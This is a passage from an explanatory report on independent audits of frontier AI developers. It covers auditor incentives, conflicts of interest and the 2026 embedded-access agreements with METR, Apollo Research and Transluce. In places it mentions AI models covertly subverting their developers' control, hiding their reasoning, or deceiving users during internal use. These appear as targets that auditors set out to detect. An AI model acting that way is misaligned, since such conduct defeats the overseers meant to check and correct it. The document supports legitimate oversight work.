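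Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut this by around 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors joining the scheme. This matters for AI auditing, where it is tempting to rely on people because they are clearly sincere.

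Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, which would exaggerate the reduction if they were errors. Capping these readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings were genuine, because the same factories had long records of violations.

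Truthful reports probably changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator could act on them. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the factories at least once.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the effect, because every factory in the new system got all four and there were too few factories to test each part separately. The parts also support each other. A factory could keep looking for a lenient auditor if auditors were not randomly assigned, and an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no re-checks.

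Incentive pay began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that incentive pay affected what auditors reported, but the evidence is weaker than the main results because it depends on nothing else having changed for just one of the groups at the same time.

### Rating agencies

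Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but the largest agencies now charge the issuer, the company or government that sells the bond. Issuers want high ratings, so these agencies have much the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat auditor.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After it switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise occurred only among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from giving higher ratings.

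A general change in the economy is an unlikely explanation because it would have affected both agencies. But the timing of S&P's switch was not random, and the comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

More recent studies of credit ratings also suggest that incentives shape findings. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them.

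### Secrets used for gain at KPMG and PwC Australia

Re-checks work only if auditors don't know which of their work will be re-checked. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects a sample of each large accounting firm's audits and keeps the selection secret. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, had done badly in these inspections.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2019 that KPMG staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. One PCAOB employee brought confidential material with him when he joined KPMG in 2015. Another passed on lists while still working at the regulator and seeking a job at KPMG. Senior KPMG staff used the lists to review and revise the paperwork for those audits before the inspections. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating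 by its staff on internal training exams.

PwC Australia misused secrets it had received as an adviser. The Australian Treasury consulted one of PwC's senior tax partners about planned laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He signed confidentiality agreements but shared the plans with colleagues, and PwC used them to win business from companies that the laws would affect. The Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates Australian tax advisers, cancelled his registration and found that PwC had failed to manage its conflicts of interest. An Australian Senate committee concluded in *PwC: A Calculated Breach of Trust* (2023) that the firm spent years covering up the breach.

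Neither the PCAOB case nor the PwC case required anyone to break into a computer system. A job offer is subtler than the bribes criminals paid to Coinbase's support agents, but it worked at the PCAOB. An AI developer could similarly learn an auditor's private tests by hiring one of its staff. The PwC case is closer to that of an auditor that also advises businesses on AI. Such an auditor would learn one developer's plans while selling advice to companies that could profit from them.

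### Who pays AI auditors

Some auditors refuse developers' money. METR relies on donations and cannot accept any that frontier AI company employees make or direct. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

METR does accept free access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for the use of their models. In March, an attacker stole $600,000 worth of model use from METR's free credits. Donations on this scale should let METR survive a quarrel with a developer, but donors cannot replace access to an unreleased model.

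Transluce has similar terms for its six-week pilot at OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that neither it nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Both sides intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating access for that assessment while it writes its report on the pilot.

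Anthropic pays one of its auditors directly. In September 2026 it announced that Accenture would embed auditors in the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than METR's reported commitments for half a year.

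Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reported that Accenture would train around 30,000 of its staff on Claude and that the two companies had agreed to invest jointly in a centre of expertise on the model. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

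On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded auditors. One of its minimum conditions is that auditors have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they examine, which Accenture does not appear to meet.

Accenture is far less dependent on any single developer than a small auditor would be, because it has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion and a similar training deal with OpenAI. But size did not prevent misconduct at KPMG or PwC, and an individual partner's career can depend on one client even if the firm does not. Anthropic has been open about the problem. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying directly because neither exists yet.

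Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has ties to two rival developers. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would embed staff at OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical essay on auditors' conflict-of-interest rules, says that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information relayed by Mowshowitz.

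If the report is right, the refusal is some evidence of independence, although a company that has received one offer may hope for a better one. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. If so, the conflict of interest is less serious, as long as nobody presents the results to the public as an independent audit.

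Undisclosed funding can damage trust even if the results are honest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

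When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, it solved only about 10% of the problems. Epoch said that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different set of problems. Epoch published the lower figure, which suggests it was not protecting its funder, but many readers had already lost confidence in the benchmark.

### Donors, job moves and share trading

Auditors who refuse developers' money are still criticized for their funding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding of AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. It reports that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund auditors, and that staff move among the companies, charities and auditors. Bak-Coleman compares this to oil companies funding a charity that pays for environmental inspections.

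The comparison describes the funding fairly, but it does not show that any donor has influenced a finding. It is also hard to say who could fund auditors under such a strict test. Governments could, although many want their own AI companies to succeed.

Bak-Coleman's second essay has more specific examples. It examines AEF-1, a standard from AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent audits. The standard's checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the audit, but not whether they recently did or soon might. Bak-Coleman gives three cases in which this mattered:

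- **METR and Anthropic:** During METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one member of the team was in talks with the company about a job. METR's checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate.
- **METR and OpenAI:** A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- **Transluce and OpenAI:** A researcher who had advised OpenAI, and whom the company credits as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of that model.

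In the first case, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own published disclosures, so METR does not seem to have hidden the talks. METR's policy has a better test than the checklist, because it asks staff to write down any possible conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Talks about a job with the company under assessment would probably fail that test for many readers.

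Other fields have rules that AI auditors could copy. The journal PNAS requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. When two American heart associations write guidelines, experts with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Banning auditors from hiring a company's former employees would go too far, because those employees know where its problems are likely to be. Charnock and colleagues mention a waiting period for auditors who move to a competitor. The METR case suggests that it should also cover moves to the company they examined.

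None of these cases shows that anyone softened a finding, and there is some evidence against it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this while still working closely with Anthropic. The criticism is mild, though, and one example is little evidence about findings that an auditor might have left out.

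Auditors' knowledge is also becoming more valuable to investors. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, so METR's staff had seen evidence about the company's progress that prospective shareholders could not see.

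Once Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, someone who knew about a bad evaluation could sell them before the public heard about it. The same knowledge might already be useful for trading shares of listed companies that own stakes in Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google. No AI auditor is publicly known to have done this.

| Source of pressure | What is documented | What is possible but not documented |
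|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Anthropic pays for Accenture's work | Accenture softens a report to keep the contract |
| Free access and computing | Developers provide both to METR and Transluce | An auditor holds back criticism to get access again |
| Ownership | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, according to Bak-Coleman | Anthropic uses its stake to learn about or influence the work at OpenAI |
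| Jobs | A METR assessor discussed a job with Anthropic, according to Bak-Coleman | The hope of a job changes a finding |
| Share trading | METR saw evidence that Anthropic kept from the public | Someone at an auditor trades on such evidence or passes it to a friend |

### Whether companies act on the findings

In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the factories. AI developers face much less of this pressure. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and auditors from March 2023 to August 2026. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper that argued for white-box access.

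Casper and his co-authors counted 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

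The true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86%, because the study counted a response only if the company published it and explicitly linked it to the finding. It missed anything a company fixed without announcing it, and companies have little reason to publicize that an outsider found a flaw in their product. Nobody outside the companies can say how much lower the true share is.

This also affects auditors' incentives. An auditor can gain the company's goodwill by being lenient, but may see no change if it is strict. The study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and energy. Without such procedures, a reform that made AI auditors as truthful as the auditors in the Gujarat experiment might improve safety much less than that experiment reduced pollution.

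### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The most direct way to apply the Gujarat results would be to create a central fund that developers or governments pay into. An independent body would choose each developer's auditor and pay the auditor a fixed fee from the fund. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. AI Evaluator Forum calls less specifically for a funding mechanism that assures auditors of support even after unflattering findings.

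The researchers raised the money for the experiment themselves, so factories in the new system paid nothing for their audits. The experiment therefore did not test a fund financed by the audited companies. If a few AI developers supplied most of a fund's money, they might threaten to withdraw unless it chose auditors they liked. Compulsory contributions and a governing board without industry members would each reduce this risk.

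The shortage of qualified auditors is the main objection to assigning them at random. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors wanted to join than the scheme needed, and 34 audit firms were working in the second year. AI has far fewer specialists, and their skills vary. A lottery that sent an expert in biological weapons to look for deceptive behaviour would produce a poor audit. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* reported that Anthropic called the supply of outside evaluations "limited".

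This objection limits the size of the lottery but does not rule it out. If only three auditors were qualified to look for deception, a fund could still choose one of them by lot. The developer could not pick the most lenient, and auditors would no longer have to compete for its favour. The fund could also pay to train new auditors, and a steady income would make it easier for people to enter the field. The objection is stronger where only one organisation can do the work, because the fund could then control only the payment.

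Less evidence supports rotation, in which a developer must change auditors every few years. Gujarat already had a three-year limit under the old system, and false reports were still common, so the limit clearly was not enough by itself, though it may have been too long or too easy to evade. Rotation also creates a security risk, because each change of auditor increases the number of people who know the developer's secrets. Moving individual staff between assignments within the same auditor might prevent close friendships with less of this risk.

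Re-checks seem more promising, because a second team can repeat an automated test or read the same transcripts. The Gujarat re-checkers were engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit the factories in the experiment, so they had no future business there to protect. Universities and government institutes could re-check AI audits in the same way. Judgements such as whether a company's safety culture is adequate would be harder to re-check, since two honest auditors might disagree.

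The small number of AI audits also makes random re-checks a weaker deterrent. Suppose each finding has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, as the readings in Gujarat did. An auditor who falsifies ten findings has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8^10), compared with 36% for an auditor who falsifies two. An AI auditor might need to distort only one important conclusion, so checkers would need to examine the main findings of every audit. This would require more experts, who are scarce, and give a second organisation access to the developer's secrets.

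None of these reforms would stop a developer from punishing an auditor by other means. Even an auditor with a guaranteed fee and a randomly assigned client depends on that client to open its systems, answer questions and approve what becomes public. How much of this the auditor can insist on depends on its contract.

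## The 2026 access agreements between AI companies and auditors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms under which auditors would work inside each company. The terms cover what the auditors may examine, which employees they may talk to and what they may publish. Outsiders know most of what they do about the contracts from announcements by the companies and the auditors, which describe the main terms but not every clause.

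### The promises behind the agreements

The agreements follow September pledges by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to give auditors employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that the access would be ongoing. Embedded auditors would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

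Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the Accord to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". On that description, it commits them to much less than Amodei and Altman offered. A company could comply by hiring an auditor to test finished models through the same interface customers use. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and suspects the company is backing away from that pledge.

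There was little agreement on what embedded auditors should get. In September Anthropic wrote that no standards existed for what they should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI made a similar point in November. No standard binds the companies, but auditors have made proposals, including an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

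An auditor that uses AEF-1, the Forum's standard, publishes a record of the conditions it worked under along with its findings. Transluce plans to do this for its pilot at OpenAI. Readers can use these records to compare audits, though AEF-1 cannot make a developer grant more access.

### The terms compared

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team's access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

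OpenAI signed access agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for the whole programme, including a secure on-site environment, a procedure for disputes, and cool-off periods. Each organisation has its own assignment. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. It sets its own priorities within that run and can test versions of the model saved during training. Goodfire will use its tools for reading models' internals to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

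The most detailed terms are those for Apollo Research and Transluce.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
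| Access | Internal tools, and staff encouraged to talk | Selected models, saved versions and training records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff approval | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI approves each person |
| Equipment | Anthropic's laptops and offices | OpenAI's secure on-site environment | OpenAI's devices and workspace |
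| Redaction right | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Appeals | Not reported | Under OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |
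| Cooling-off | Not reported | Yes, length not reported | Yes, length not reported |

The Anthropic agreement gives a group of people general access, while OpenAI gives each group the access OpenAI thinks a particular question requires. OpenAI's approach limits what any one auditor could leak. Transluce's staff, for example, will learn much less about the company in six weeks than an employee would. But an auditor with a narrow assignment is unlikely to find a problem that nobody suspected. The Hugging Face break-in surprised OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have written an assignment to look for it.

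Gyges thinks even employee-like access would not make METR a real check on Anthropic. A bank supervisor has a regulator's authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which answer part of the criticism because Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, even one with damaging findings. Anthropic can probably still end the arrangement after such a report, since Amodei described the commitment as unilateral. METR's main protection may be that ending it would make Anthropic look bad.

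### Negotiations over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what auditors could publish. A month earlier, Amodei had said that auditors should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence" soon afterwards.

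The sources said the companies feared embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. One source said the negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the auditors work, and barring auditors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some auditors seemed to have progressed. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a week later, so the reported timing is plausible. But the sources may have had an interest in the outcome, since a story about secret demands would help anyone negotiating for better terms.

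Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its work with auditors. Auditors it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms that were still getting to know its models. OpenAI said it was not asking for approval over entire reports. Its usual practice is to take out confidential details, and auditors can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

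Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story. A right to approve a report is a veto, even if the company intends it only for new auditors. The promise to METR is therefore not a general policy, and Accenture would presumably count as a new firm. New auditors may well misread a result or fail to recognise a trade secret, but Anthropic does not need a veto to deal with either problem, because it could correct factual errors and redact specific details.

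### Redaction

Information that would help a rival train a better model is often what an auditor needs to support a conclusion. The clearest example is METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

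METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. That is a legitimate aim, and even people who worry about the speed of AI development might support it.

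The cuts still leave readers heavily dependent on METR's judgement. In the remaining benchmark analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A reader with only these numbers could argue that progress had hardly sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. The hidden evidence did not settle the matter for METR either, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

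For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The right is limited because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

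The October terms are narrower. According to Сизов, Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential communications with lawyers, and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted information.

Fixed categories improve on a right to remove "non-public information", which could cover nearly an entire report because almost everything an embedded auditor sees is non-public. They also let METR check whether the removed text fits a category. If Anthropic removed a paragraph about a faulty safety monitor as customer data, METR could object that the paragraph contained none. But how much more METR can publish depends on the full list of categories. Anthropic's announcement gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material.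 If the categories cover those broadly, Anthropic could still remove much of the same kind of evidence.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce uses the broad wording, but its agreement with Apollo differs. According to a statement by Apollo that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule depends on OpenAI's motive, which is difficult to prove because a company that dislikes a finding about its training methods will usually also have a genuine secret to protect.

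Transluce also cannot publish results about OpenAI's unreleased models, although it will have access to at least one. It could not, for example, publish a finding that an unreleased model was deceiving its users inside OpenAI. OpenAI could reasonably worry that such results would reveal an unannounced product, but the dangers of using models internally are one of the main reasons for embedding auditors.

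It could tell the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive a complete, unredacted version of Transluce's findings, so someone outside OpenAI's management can compare it with the public version. The public can't make that comparison and may not find out what the committee does about any differences.

Not every assessment is heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment dealt with how quickly a company was improving its models, which is closer to the core of its business. With deeper access, more of an auditor's reasoning may also depend on secrets, but two reports are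 too few to show a trend.

An auditor who reads confidential documents can sometimes correct the public version without publishing the confidential one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic produced in August. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

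METR had read the private version, and calculated from one of its leading indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess. But it left out an uncertainty that readers would have wanted to know about, and disclosing it would hardly have helped a competitor.

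### What employees can tell an auditor

Auditors learn a lot from conversations, and the Apollo agreement restricts how they can use them. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo cannot simply publish this. It has two options:

1. It can establish the fact independently, for example by finding the gap in the monitor's logs.
2. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the statement is correct.

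If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember things, joke and repeat rumours, and they may speak more freely if they know that casual remarks will not appear in a report. A formal statement is also more reliable than gossip, and OpenAI would be responsible if it were false.

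But the attestation rule also gives OpenAI influence over which testimony Apollo can use, and it restricts Apollo more when the scope of its assignment is narrow. Apollo could confirm the engineer's story without OpenAI's help if it had access to all the logs, but if the logs are outside its assignment, OpenAI decides whether the story appears.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", but told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to them at all.

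OpenAI replied that auditors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. This helps an auditor who knows whom to ask, but not an employee who wants to report a problem without managers finding out. Such an employee would have to trust that OpenAI would not mind. Many would probably stay silent, so there would be no conversation for the final report to mention.

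### Disputes over scope at OpenAI

Critics told NPR within days of the November announcement that the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Von Arx said the auditors had very narrow access and that none of them could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, defended the programme. Ahmad said the company was giving auditors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those that mattered most for checking key safety claims. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

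Both sides can be right, because access can be deep in one area and absent in the rest. METR can examine a major training run in far more detail than a customer could, but the first phase of its assignment covers only that run. The critics still have the stronger case on the pledge. An employee can follow a problem from one team to another, ask a colleague about it and read old messages. OpenAI's auditors can do this only to the extent that OpenAI agrees.

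Apollo's dispute with OpenAI became public in early December, about three weeks after they announced the pilot. Apollo Research had said it would examine four questions:

- Does training give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control?
- Can tests provoke such behaviour?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
- Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

For the first of two stages, OpenAI promised access to selected models and saved versions, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers.

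Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then said that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said such limited access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation.

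The published terms promise "selected" models and "relevant" data, which each side can read in its own way, so they do not settle who is right. OpenAI may have been describing only the first stage, in which case the other questions could come later, but Meinke's complaint was about the full assessment. If Meinke is right, Apollo will have little direct evidence of how OpenAI's models behave during internal use, and getting that evidence was one of its main reasons for wanting to be embedded.

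According to EconoTimes, Apollo said before the December dispute that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it went ahead anyway. That may have been sensible, because limited access could still reveal a serious problem and lead to better terms later. The decision also shows how weak an auditor's bargaining position can be, because Apollo gets no access if it refuses a bad offer.

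A vague scope helps the developer more after the auditor has signed, because by then the auditor has announced the project and assigned six people to it for four months, which makes it hard to withdraw. The developer loses little by interpreting the contract narrowly, and may have an honest reason to do so, since each extra dataset could leak. A contract could reduce this problem by naming the training runs, systems and teams that the auditor can examine, or by letting a neutral person decide what "relevant" means.

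Under Transluce's contract with OpenAI, Transluce's staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree with a refusal, they can appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise the matter with the committee directly. Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will be able to judge the refusals at least in outline.

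### Staffing, equipment and timing

Several less controversial terms can also serve two purposes.

| Term | What it protects | How a developer could misuse it | What would alert a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of staff | Keeps out people who pose a security risk or have a conflict of interest | Reject an auditor's most critical experts | A list of rejections, with reasons |
| Company equipment | Makes it harder to take files away | Watch which files the auditors open and prepare a defence | A statement of what the company can monitor |
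| Cool-off periods | Keep secrets from reaching a rival through a new assignment or job | Reduce the number of experts available to other auditors | The length of the period and who it covers |
| Disclosure period before publication | Gives the company time to fix a dangerous flaw | Delay bad news until after a product launch | The dates when the company received and cleared the report |

There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has misused any of these terms. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds. But it could also cite "confidentiality" to reject a researcher who has embarrassed the company before. Transluce promises to report refused requests for access, but its announcement does not mention reporting staff whom OpenAI rejects.

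Cool-off periods could be the most burdensome of these terms because so few people are qualified. For example, if auditors had to wait six months between four-month placements at rival developers, an expert who alternated between rivals could do embedded work for only four months in every ten. If experts could return to the same developer without waiting, the rule would encourage them to keep working with one company. That would protect secrets, but it would also give friendships more time to form and make experts more dependent on that company.

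A rule against working with more than one AI company at a time would do less damage if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could send different people to each. If METR itself had to choose one, it would lose the chance to compare them, and another auditor might have to learn the same skills from the beginning.

### How a reader could detect pressure

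Readers cannot see a redacted paragraph or hear a conversation that OpenAI declined to confirm, so they depend on what the auditor can say about the restriction. Apollo Research calls the right to discuss restrictions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its agreement. The December complaint suggests that this right is of some use, because without it the public might have learned about the disagreement over scope only from a leak, if at all.

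The auditors have somewhat different rights to comment on companies' restrictions and refusals. METR can say whether Anthropic's redactions are justified. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and name the refused attestations as a limitation. Transluce can describe refused requests for access and say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. An agreement that combined all these rights would make pressure on an auditor much easier to detect without requiring the auditor to publish a secret.

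A notice that the company redacted something is the weakest of these signals, because companies also have innocent reasons to redact. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of audits find evidence that would seriously embarrass the company. The company redacts heavily in 90% of those audits, and in 60% of the others because they contain trade secrets. A reader who knows only that a report is heavily redacted should raise their estimate of the chance of embarrassing evidence only slightly, from 20% to about 27%.

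Now suppose the auditor can also say that the redactions are unjustified. An outspoken auditor does so in 70% of the heavily redacted reports with embarrassing evidence and in 5% of those without it. For an auditor who fears losing access, the first figure falls to 20% and the second stays at 5%.

| What the reader learns about a heavily redacted report | Chance of embarrassing evidence, outspoken auditor | Chance of embarrassing evidence, fearful auditor |
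|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 27% | 27% |
| The auditor objects | 84% | 60% |
| The auditor does not object | 11% | 24% |

An objection is a strong warning whether the auditor is outspoken or fearful, but the difference matters more when the auditor raises none. Readers can be fairly reassured by an outspoken auditor's silence but learn almost nothing from a fearful one's, even though both have the same contractual right. Readers therefore also need to know what the auditor could lose by objecting, such as the follow-up assessment that Transluce still has to negotiate with OpenAI.

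## Structured access: limiting what an auditor can see and take

Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own machines, and the auditor works with it through controlled interfaces or in controlled rooms. A contract can forbid the auditor to copy the model, but it won't stop someone who steals the auditor's login. Structured access limits that person to what the interface allows.

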